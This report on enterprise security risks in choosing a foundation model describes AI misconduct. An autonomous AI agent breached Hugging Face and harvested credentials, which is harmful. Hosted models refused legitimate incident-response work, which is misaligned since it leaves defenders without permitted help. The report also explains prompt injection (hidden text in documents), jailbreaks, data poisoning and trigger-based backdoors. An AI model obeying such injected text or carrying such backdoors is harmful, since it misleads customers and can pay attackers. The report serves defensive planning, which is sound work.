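# Security Risks in Choosing a Foundation Model for Enterprise Generative AI

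## What an enterprise chooses when it chooses a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. Companies that build generative AI applications, such as customer-service assistants or tools that draft contracts, usually start from another organisation's foundation model, in large part because of cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) puts the computing cost of training one mid-sized model at about $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research needed to develop the training method, which few insurers or hospitals want to pay for.

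Adopting an outside foundation model carries security risks that buying ordinary software does not. The enterprise has to trust the model's maker and often a separate host. It also inherits weaknesses it cannot fully repair, because they are in the model's billions of parameters, which auditors cannot read the way they read source code.

### How a language model is made

Most of these applications run on language models. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the result.

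Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions closer to the actual text. In post-training, developers first show the model questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning). Finally, they have the model produce its own answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning).

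The Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can see how training was divided between stages. Ettinger and colleagues report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

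Developers commonly use that short second phase to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, although *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) notes that newer methods begin during pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained, often called a base model, has mostly learned to continue text. A plausible continuation of a harmful question may well be the answer.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared the safety of twelve released versions of the smaller Olmo 3. They gave each version harmful requests from two public test sets, took one answer per request, and used another AI model to judge whether the answer gave real help. On SORRY-Bench, the pretrained-only version gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the finished instruction-trained version. On AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. Training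 may not explain all of the gap, since the pretrained-only version received the requests as raw text and the later versions received them in chat format.

Further rounds of training did not always help. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the rates were 3.0% and 4.8%, lower than in the finished model. One version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on general tasks reached 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, which is worse than with no post-training. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing only that a model has had post-training.

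*Base LLMs refuse too*, a study of older and smaller models, found that pretrained-only models refuse some harmful requests, though less often than their chat versions, which refused 90%. In two of the models, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that pretraining had already produced. Still, an enterprise that picks a pretrained-only model for its flexibility has to do most of the work of adding protections.

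### Three ways to get a model

An enterprise can use a model through the developer's own service, sending text over the internet and getting text back without holding a copy of the weights. A model available only through a service is called a closed model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for others to download, run and modify. An enterprise can run the model on its own servers or pay a cloud company to run it. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers from the law firm Cooley, calls the second arrangement managed inference. For example, Microsoft announced that its Azure cloud would offer Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models through pay-as-you-go interfaces, with no infrastructure for the customer to manage.

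Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Cooley points out that many come with custom licences, which may limit commercial use or further training. Most open-weight releases also leave out the training data, so a buyer can run the model without knowing what data it was trained on.

Published weights help attackers as well. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply. An attacker with a copy can also practise in private. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks, reports that some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. The division of security duties between the enterprise, host and developer depends on the route too.

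### One request to a claims assistant

Suppose a home insurer builds a claims assistant. A customer writes that a pipe burst in her kitchen on Saturday, asks whether her policy covers the floor, and attaches her plumber's report. Before the model reads any of this, the insurer's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read for this answer.

| Part of the context | In the claims assistant | Who wrote it |
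|---|---|---|
| Instructions (the "system prompt") | Discuss only this customer's claims; send any payment above £500 to a person | The insurer's developers |
| Few-shot examples | Four old claims, each with a good reply | Claims staff, quoting past customers |
| Retrieved documents | The policy's clause on escaping water; two pages of the claims manual | The insurer, and sometimes outside firms |
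| Tool results | Her claims history from the customer database | Staff, repairers and the customer |
| The customer's message | Her question and the plumber's report | The customer, and a plumber the insurer has never met |

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples of the task into the context for the model to imitate. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store for each question and adds the passages it finds to the context. Neither method changes the model's weights, and the model keeps nothing from either after the answer is finished.

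The model then produces a reply. It may also produce a tool call, which is structured text that the insurer's software executes to take an action, such as opening a claim or releasing an emergency payment of up to £500. An application that feeds the results of these actions back to the model for the next step is an agent.

The insurer might have fine-tuned the model months before the pipe burst, training it further on ten thousand old claim letters to teach it the house style. That training would have changed the model's weights or added a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The letters would all affect the customer's answer, even though none of them appear in her context. The insurer can delete a page from its document store in a minute, but to remove one letter's influence from the weights with certainty, it would have to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained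 on that letter and retrain without it.

### Why instructions and data share a channel

The insurer's developers can tell the rows of that table apart, but the model receives them as one run of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. The formula places no restriction on d, so the outside data can contain instructions.

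Engineers have met this problem before. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign fixed this by giving the signals their own channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Properly written queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data.

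Prompt injection in language models has no cure at present, and may never have one. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model does not separate instructions from data; it only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to favour one part of the text over another, which makes it less likely to confuse the two but does not rule it out.

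They do this mainly with role labels, hidden markers that show whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels determine how the model represents text internally. The study wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier scored passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. The model's internal activity therefore depended more on how the text sounded than on its label. In the insurer's case, the model may treat a line in the plumber's report as an order from the customer if it sounds like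 one.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that hostile data can do harm without containing any instructions, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. If the plumber's invoice carries a thief's account number, an assistant that copies the number into a payment will pay the thief while following only the insurer's instructions.

### Who attacks, and what they want

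Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four categories: disrupting the service, making it produce wrong results, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. They include agent hijacking in the second category. For a company whose assistant can pay out money, unauthorised actions deserve a separate category.

Some attackers act before the insurer receives the model. Data poisoning means placing material in training data, or in a document store, to change what a model does. For example, an attacker might buy a lapsed web domain that a training set still lists and fill it with false pages about insurance law. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as recommending payment for any claim that contains a particular odd phrase. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by uploading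 an altered copy of a popular open-weight model. These attackers usually want the model to give a wrong answer or take a wrong action at a moment they choose.

An outsider can attack the assistant without logging in or touching the model, by writing something that the model will later read. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page. For example, the plumber's report might contain an instruction to approve the claim, written in white text on a white background. An attacker could also use hidden text to request the customer's file, or to give the model a task so long that the service stalls. Vassilev and colleagues note that the victim is often the legitimate user, who doesn't know the text is there.

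In direct prompt injection, a hostile customer puts the attack in their own message, for example a fake notice from the insurer claiming to raise the payment limit. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets the model to do something its safeguards should refuse, as when a fraudster presents a request for a forged repair invoice as a scene in a play. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking, which breaks a safety policy, from injection, which takes over the application's instructions. One message can do both, and many writers use the terms loosely.

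Insiders have less need to trick the model. An employee or contractor who can edit the system prompt, document store or logs can copy customers' files, add a false page to the claims manual or switch off a filter. Someone who obtains stored data does not need to attack the model, so even a model that resists every attack would not protect the names, addresses and medical details in conversation logs, training files and copies of the document store.

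One adversary can play several of these roles. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe one who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and then uses the agent's access to extend the attack.

### What the model settles and what the application settles

Drawing on 62 interviews with data and technology executives, Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026) distinguish embedded risks, which come with the technology, from enacted risks, which come from an organisation's own decisions. The choice of model determines most of the embedded risks, including how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, how easily injected text diverts it from its task, and what may be hidden in its weights. These risks can change after the purchase, because a vendor's update can alter the model's behaviour, as Stackpole reports in *Where to look for generative AI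 risks*. The application's design determines what the assistant can read, which tools it can call, and who checks the result. Engineers distinguish model-level safeguards, which training puts into the weights, from system-level safeguards such as filters, permissions, monitoring and human approval.

A model that is easy to attack can be safer to deploy than one that resists most attacks, depending on what each can access and do. If the insurer picks a model that almost any injection can manipulate, but lets it see only public policy wording and the customer's message, and has a claims handler read each draft before it goes out, a successful attack produces a bad draft. If it picks the model with the best scores on the market, but gives it access to every customer's file and authority to send payments unchecked, a successful attack could expose those files or send money to the attacker. Measured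 attack success rates differ a good deal between models, but even a low rate gives little protection when an attacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once.

David C passes on a design rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While the plumber's report is in the context, the claims assistant should be able to do only what the insurer would let a plumber do, which does not include releasing money. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an application if the application cannot work under such limits and its owner cannot accept the remaining risk.

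However, permissions do not prevent false answers. A backdoor or a poisoned page can cause the model to tell the customer that her policy excludes burst pipes when it does not, without reading a forbidden file or calling a forbidden tool. Unless someone checks the answer against the policy, she may never make her claim.

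## Choosing who will run the model

The home insurer can run its claims assistant through a developer's service, on a cloud host or on its own servers. The choice determines which security jobs the insurer's own team must do. The table shows how these jobs are usually divided, though contracts vary.

| Duty | Developer's service | Open-weight model on a cloud host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
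| Patch the serving software | Developer | Host | Enterprise |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Developer runs general filters; enterprise adds its own | Host usually offers filters; enterprise chooses and sets them | Enterprise |
| Watch for abuse | Developer watches across customers; enterprise watches its users | Host watches its platform, as far as the contract says; enterprise watches its users | Enterprise |
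| Keep logs | Developer, under its retention terms; enterprise logs the application | Host, under its retention terms; enterprise logs the application | Enterprise |
| Answer for an incident | Developer for the service; enterprise for the application | Host for the platform; enterprise for the application and the choice of model | Enterprise, often with nobody to claim against |

The enterprise has security work to do whoever runs the model. For example, a developer may catch a user who asks its model for malware, but it cannot know that the account number on a plumber's invoice belongs to a thief.

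Two common arrangements fit the table less neatly. A company that rents bare servers from a cloud provider and installs a model on them counts as self-hosting here, because the provider maintains the machines but the company manages everything running on them. When a cloud company sells access to another developer's closed model, the developer's duties may be split between the two, so the buyer needs a contract that specifies who is responsible for each duty.

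The law firm Cooley warns that a company that self-hosts an open-weight model may also have no indemnity (a supplier's promise to cover certain legal losses) if the model's output infringes a copyright or is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. It recommends human review, documentation and technical checks to compensate. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that lower costs, privacy and control are drawing organisations to open-weight models, but that many of them leave the accompanying risks unaddressed.

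### What Microsoft and Nvidia advise

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which Scovetta (2026) introduced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Both companies benefit from guidance that treats the risks as manageable, because Microsoft rents out cloud hosting for models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them and publishes the Nemotron open-weight models. Miller (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that, three months before the guidance appeared, the two had joined Meta and other technology companies in urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly.

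*With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) quotes an argument whose central claim is that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". The argument starts from the observation that open and closed models share many underlying weaknesses. For example, hidden text in a plumber's report can divert either kind from its task. How much harm follows depends on the model, what the company uses it for and which safeguards surround it. Openness changes who supplies those safeguards. Closed models often come with filters and monitoring from the provider, while open-weight models often arrive as only the model files. Whoever holds the files can also alter or remove the model's safety training, so the original provider can no longer enforce its protections everywhere.

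The claim holds up, but largely because it includes the word "alone". Openness still affects risk when two deployments are otherwise identical. One reason is that attackers can practise on their own copy of an open model. Another is that the developer of a closed model can respond to a serious weakness by changing the service for every customer at once, whereas the publisher of open weights can only release a new version, which users may not install.

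The guidance sorts risks into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between humans and AI, and bias. It divides these into 30 narrower types. This breadth is useful to the insurer, whose security team might otherwise test for injected instructions but forget to check whether the assistant treats claimants differently because of their names. Markovic also notes that a company should establish where a model file came from before testing how the model behaves.

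On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a toolkit for assessing these risks, with contributions from Microsoft and other partners. It measures how a model behaves in particular risk areas and whether a safeguard improves that behaviour. Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026) reports that the security firm Alice is contributing seven open test sets built from real attacks, and that Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, is contributing a dozen tests. 凤凰网's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the toolkit also includes methods for further training, so a company can find a weakness, train the model against it and measure again. Cisco has added tools for checking code, tool calls and personal information.

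A buyer who does not want to run tests can look at the Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Techkoll says the index applies parts of the taxonomy to open and closed models using the same tests. It starts with cybersecurity and harmful content, so the insurer still has to do its own testing on data protection and bias.

Published results from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, show why a self-hosting company should care about such measurements. Scale AI tested and retrained Nvidia's Nemotron models in four of the taxonomy's risk areas. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) starts with the case of an analyst on a network with no internet connection, where no provider filters what passes between the user and the model. The model itself has to refuse a dangerous request and still answer a harmless one that resembles it.

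Scale AI measured the effect of extra safety training with its own benchmark, FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. Lower scores mean less risk. The training cut the risk score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 25.8 to 15.3 when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and from 56.4 to 38.1 when it did not. The retrained model was therefore riskier without reasoning than the original was with it, and a company that hosts the model itself might well switch reasoning off to save money or time.

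The training had a price too. With reasoning on, the score for refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%.

In another test, which is directly relevant to insurance, Scale AI wrote 260 requests to profile people, for example by guessing who was foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. A second model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined 8% of the profiling requests before training and 59% after, while still completing 99.8% of the lawful ones. The trained model still failed to decline about two in five improper requests, and an insurer that ran it without further checks would have to catch those itself. Scale AI sells this kind of training and built both tests, so a buyer has reason to repeat them on its own tasks.

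### What self-hosting adds to the attack surface

To run a model, a company needs an inference server, which is the program that loads the weights, queues requests and sends back the answers. Customers' messages and retrieved documents pass through it. An attacker who takes over the server can read this traffic and rewrite the replies without needing a jailbreak.

In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, Nvidia's widely used inference server. An oversized request produced an error message that revealed the name of a private area of memory. Triton's public interface then let the caller use that name to read and write that memory. An attacker with no login could use this access to run their own code on the server, then steal the model's weights, read customers' data, change the model's answers or move further into the network. Nvidia fixed the flaws in a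 new release, which protected the companies that installed it.

The open-source inference server vLLM had a different weakness, which its maintainers disclosed in November 2025. The server let callers send text already converted to numbers but did not check those numbers properly. A malformed request could crash the server and might let the attacker run code. Part of the cause was that PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM uses, had stopped making a certain safety check by default. A self-hosting company therefore has to follow security notices for the inference server, its supporting libraries, drivers and container software.

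Developers and cloud hosts also run flawed software, sometimes the same programs, but they employ people to read security notices and replace vulnerable versions across thousands of machines. An insurer with two engineers looking after its model may patch a week late, or may not know which version it is running. The insurer can reduce the danger, but someone has to do the ordinary security work of keeping the inference server off the public internet, requiring a login even from internal systems, and blocking the server from opening outside connections.

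### The Hugging Face intrusion

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a public library where developers share models and datasets, tested both sides of the hosting argument. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software to run code on one machine. The attacker then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend.

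An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole campaign, spreading many thousands of actions across short-lived computing environments. It accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. When it disclosed the attack, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had accessed partner or customer data.

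The attacker got in through a system that the company ran itself to process files from outsiders, which is a warning for anyone considering self-hosting. An insurer that hosts a model and builds a pipeline to take in claim documents or training data would be running the same kind of system.

Hugging Face's investigation of the breach, however, showed a drawback of using models run by their developers. The company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models through their developers' services, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident response. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator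 from an attacker because both would send the same text.

The Hugging Face team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face says its AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, none of the attacker's data, or the credentials in it, left Hugging Face. The company advises defenders to have a capable self-hosted model "vetted and ready before an incident", and adds that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

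One reply is that developers already had ways to give defenders access. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. Epoch AI describes this programme, Project Glasswing, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Vetted access of this kind lets a provider relax its safeguards for a known security team while keeping them for everyone else.

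This answers part of the complaint. Vetting takes time, so a company can hardly count on enrolling during a weekend attack. A programme for selected organisations may also exclude a mid-sized insurer. An enrolled company would still send attack logs to an outside firm, though it could cancel or mask the stolen credentials first. A self-hosted model avoids these problems, but only for a company that has the hardware and has practised using it. Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running models, and it has a commercial interest in open ones.

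Other companies soon drew on the episode. *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* (Patience, Montenegro and Ashley, 2026) reports that by 28 July Nvidia and more than 35 partners, including Microsoft and Hugging Face, had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. The alliance's own case is more moderate than that title suggests. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need leading models of both kinds, and that security depends on permissions, logs and guardrails as well as on whether the weights are open. The incident supports this moderate case by showing that hosted safeguards can fail a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but a single incident doesn't show how often they do.

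The same thing might happen on a smaller scale in the claims department, where an assistant might refuse to summarise a fire investigator's report because it describes how an arsonist built an incendiary device. The insurer can test for this before signing a contract by running its most unpleasant real documents through the service.

### Losing access to the model

Losing the supplier of a foundation model is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because security test results apply only to the model the company tested. If the insurer's model suddenly becomes unavailable, the insurer must either stop the service or switch to a replacement that may refuse different requests and be vulnerable to different prompt injections. Staff under pressure to restore the service may skip testing the replacement.

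A provider can retire a model, close an account or restrict what the model will do. A restriction can affect only some requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Customers in this situation keep their access but do not always get the model they chose.

Governments can also intervene. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes two weeks in 2026 in which the US government and Anthropic each restricted what others could do with frontier models. Open-weight models face political risk too. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta issued an appeal to try to prevent broad restrictions.

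Reuters reported in 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's leading models. Such limits could affect many companies abroad. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over one recent year, compared with 36.5% for American models, although a download does not mean that a company used the model.

Licence terms can become stricter from one version of a model to the next. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, withheld rights to the image-reading models from companies based in the European Union, an exclusion absent from Llama 3.1's licence. An enterprise that plans to upgrade within one family of models should not assume that the new version's licence will allow it.

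Downloading a copy of the model reduces the risk of losing access to it. Nobody can switch the copy off from outside, and a foreign government that closes access to future versions cannot take back the files. But a new law or a customer's contract can still forbid the model's use, and without later releases the copy becomes outdated and keeps any weaknesses that researchers find in it.

Managed hosting of an open-weight model falls in between. The host can stop offering the model, but the enterprise can take the same weights to another host. It would need to repeat its main tests there, since the new host may use different filters or a compressed version of the model. A closed model is harder to move, because only its developer and the hosts it licenses can run it.

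On any of these routes, the practical precaution is to keep a second model that has passed the same security tests and to rehearse switching to it. The insurer can also negotiate a notice period for model withdrawals and keep its prompts, filters and test cases in a form that does not depend on one supplier.

### Conditions that favour each route

A developer's service suits a company with a small security team, data it may lawfully send outside the company, and tasks that the developer's safeguards do not obstruct. The developer handles patching and broad abuse monitoring, so the company can focus on permissions and human approval. The company also has to accept that the developer may change or withdraw the model on its own schedule.

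Managed hosting of an open-weight model makes more sense when the enterprise wants to keep using a version it has tested, or to be able to change hosts, but has no staff to run inference servers. The enterprise must be ready to choose and configure its own filters, because the host may have switched on very few of the protections that come with a closed service.

Self-hosting is the strongest choice when data cannot leave the company's network, when the network has no outside connection, or when the work involves material that hosted models refuse to handle. It also suits a service that must keep running whatever a supplier decides. But self-hosting is less secure than using a provider unless the company can patch within days of a security notice, monitor the system at night and at weekends, and build the filters that a provider would otherwise supply.

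A company can use more than one route. The insurer might buy a hosted service for claims and give its security team an open-weight model on an isolated machine for investigating break-ins. The team would need to patch that machine and practice using it regularly, as with any other emergency equipment.

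## Checking the model's origin and files

An open-weight model comes as a folder of large weight files, small configuration files and sometimes program code. Before the insurer's engineers use the model, they need its provenance, which is evidence of who made these files, which earlier models and data went into them, and whether anyone has altered them.

The checks have a natural order:

1. Identify the exact release.
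2. Trace its parent models.
3. Verify the publisher's signature or hash.
4. Inspect the files.
5. Load them on an isolated machine.
6. Record the results in a bill of materials.

An enterprise that buys a closed model as a service never has the model's files, so it can only ask the provider about the models it was built from and record the answer.

### Why origin comes before behaviour

Markovic reports that Microsoft and Nvidia jointly advise enterprises to "establish provenance before behavior" because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". If the insurer tests a model with 10,000 questions, it learns only how the model answered those questions. A second file could give the same answers but behave differently on the next question, because someone had planted a response to a phrase that wasn't in the test.

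Ordinary quality tests can miss a tampered copy of a model. According to Markovic, retraining a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without making it worse at its job. An altered copy of a well-known model might therefore write claims letters as well as the original.

There are also practical reasons to check a model's origin and files before testing it. The insurer can rely on a test result only if it knows that the tested file is the one running in production. Some model files can also run code on the computer that opens them, so an engineer who tests a file before checking it may run an attacker's code.

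A genuine model from an honest publisher can still be unsafe, for example because it is easy to jailbreak, so the behavioural tests follow these checks.

### Identifying the exact release

A name such as "Llama" covers many releases in several sizes, along with thousands of copies that other people have modified. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name, and the owner can upload new files to that address at any time. The insurer should therefore record the revision number, which identifies one fixed state of the files, and set its software to download only that revision.

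An account name can also pass to a new owner. When the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, somebody else can register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still fetches the model by name then receives the new file. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this weakness in September 2025. The team registered abandoned names whose models were still listed in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues, and uploaded replacements. When the researchers deployed the replacements from those catalogues, the files gave the team access to the machines running the models.

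Specifying a fixed revision number prevents this attack because the newcomer cannot reproduce the old revision. Keeping a copy in the insurer's own storage adds further protection because production systems then do not need to contact the public library.

### Tracing the parents

Many models are modified versions of other models. A publisher may train someone else's weights further and release the result under a new name. The new model can inherit the original's flaws and licence terms.

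Composer 2 is the best-known recent case. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, launched the model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn exposed the connection within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's internal name, which referred to Kimi.

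Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* reports that he found it identical to Kimi's and publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting the licence. Moonshot's official account soon posted a friendlier statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. It congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

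The licence was apparently in order, but customers had not known what they were using. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. That figure does not measure the base's share of the risk, because Cursor's training began with Kimi's weights and nobody can assume that later training removes whatever was in them.

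Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the parent model as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on efficiency, prediction of Cursor's own code, programming knowledge and ability to track changing states. These are sensible criteria for a coding model, but none concerns security. A buyer of a product built on another model should ask the vendor to name the parent models in the contract and to give notice when they change.

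### Comparing weights to find a parent

When the documents are missing or doubtful, software can compare the model's weights with those of known models to look for signs of shared origin. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so models trained by different teams end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays measurably close to the original.

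Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, for checking whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configuration files. If the result is inconclusive, it compares their weights in five ways. One method compares the distances between the lists of numbers that represent each token, a pattern that differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning. Another directly compares the values in matching layers, which show almost no correlation in unrelated models. The tool combines the five results into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin.

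Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. Its only errors were four related pairs that it failed to recognise, in which the maker had drastically rebuilt the model, for example by shrinking twelve layers to four or replacing the whole vocabulary. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed descendant. Cisco chose the pairs itself, and the tool might do less well in an outside test.

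The tool leaves tokenizers out of its score because developers often reuse one another's. StableLM and Pythia, for instance, share a tokenizer but no weights. Du's discovery about Composer 2 was therefore a strong lead that needed confirmation, which the internal name and Cursor's admission provided.

Other methods compare the models' outputs, which helps when outsiders cannot download the weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a trial of one such method on 176 models. The method recognised 146 of 160 true parent-and-child pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking a model against the more than two million on Hugging Face would return more than 800 false relatives, so a buyer should use the method to check a short list of suspected parents.

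*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that most lineage tests give no guarantee about how often they identify the wrong model as a relative. Its method returns a list of likely relatives and lets the user set the error rate in advance. With two true relatives among 50 candidates and the error rate set at 5%, the method achieved 96% coverage, and its lists averaged 2.1 models.

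*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also controls false accusations. Its test relies on models' stronger memorization of recent training examples than of early ones. If a suspect model's memorization follows the order in which a developer used its training data, the suspect was probably derived from that developer's model. A developer can use the test to catch anyone who copies its model, but the insurer could not run it on most models because few publishers reveal the order of their data.

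A maker may also try to disguise a copy by rearranging its weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged. The score in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) stayed stable under such rearrangement and separated a model's descendants from models that had only learned to imitate it. The paper cautions that a score alone does not prove provenance or wrongdoing, and recommends combining it with release records and human review.

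### What Cisco found in Nvidia's models

In August 2026, Cisco and the company VAIL applied two of these methods to Nvidia's Nemotron models in *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The example is politically awkward because Nvidia is American, but its public documents show that it built some Nemotron models from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. It built others from Meta's Llama or from weights it trained itself.

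Cisco's tool compared weights across a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL compared the outputs of 1,159 models on fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted the Qwen models among the 15 most similar models by Cisco's comparison and the 100 most similar by VAIL's.

| Documented starting weights | Average share of Qwen neighbours, Cisco (range) | Average share of Qwen neighbours, VAIL (range) |
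|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Under both methods, the averages are consistent with the documented ancestry, so traces of a parent remain detectable after further training and a change of publisher. But an engineer could not reliably infer one model's ancestry from this statistic. In Cisco's results, the models with Qwen parents and those with Nvidia's own weights both range from 7% to 33%. In VAIL's results, at least one model with a documented Qwen parent had no Qwen model among its hundred nearest neighbours.

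The study also did not uncover any undisclosed parent models, because it needed Nvidia's documents to sort the models. Buyers can still use this kind of comparison to check a publisher's claims. If a publisher states that it trained a model from scratch and a comparison finds a closely related model, the buyer has grounds to ask for an explanation.

### Verifying a hash and a signature

Once the insurer knows which release it wants, it must confirm that the files on its disk are that release. It can compute each file's hash, a short string that a standard formula produces from the file, and compare it with the published hash. If one digit of one weight changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows how to build a second file with the same hash under SHA-256, the common formula. A match therefore shows that the insurer's file is identical to the one used to compute the published hash.

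A matching hash does not show who published the file. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it, and the two will match.

A digital signature ties a model's files to the holder of a secret key. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company signs models in its own catalogue, as it has done for every model it publishes there since March 2025. The signing software lists all the model's files with their hashes, then signs the list with Nvidia's secret key. A customer checks the signature with Nvidia's public certificate. Because the list covers the configuration and tokenizer files as well as the weights, an attacker cannot change any of them without invalidating the signature.

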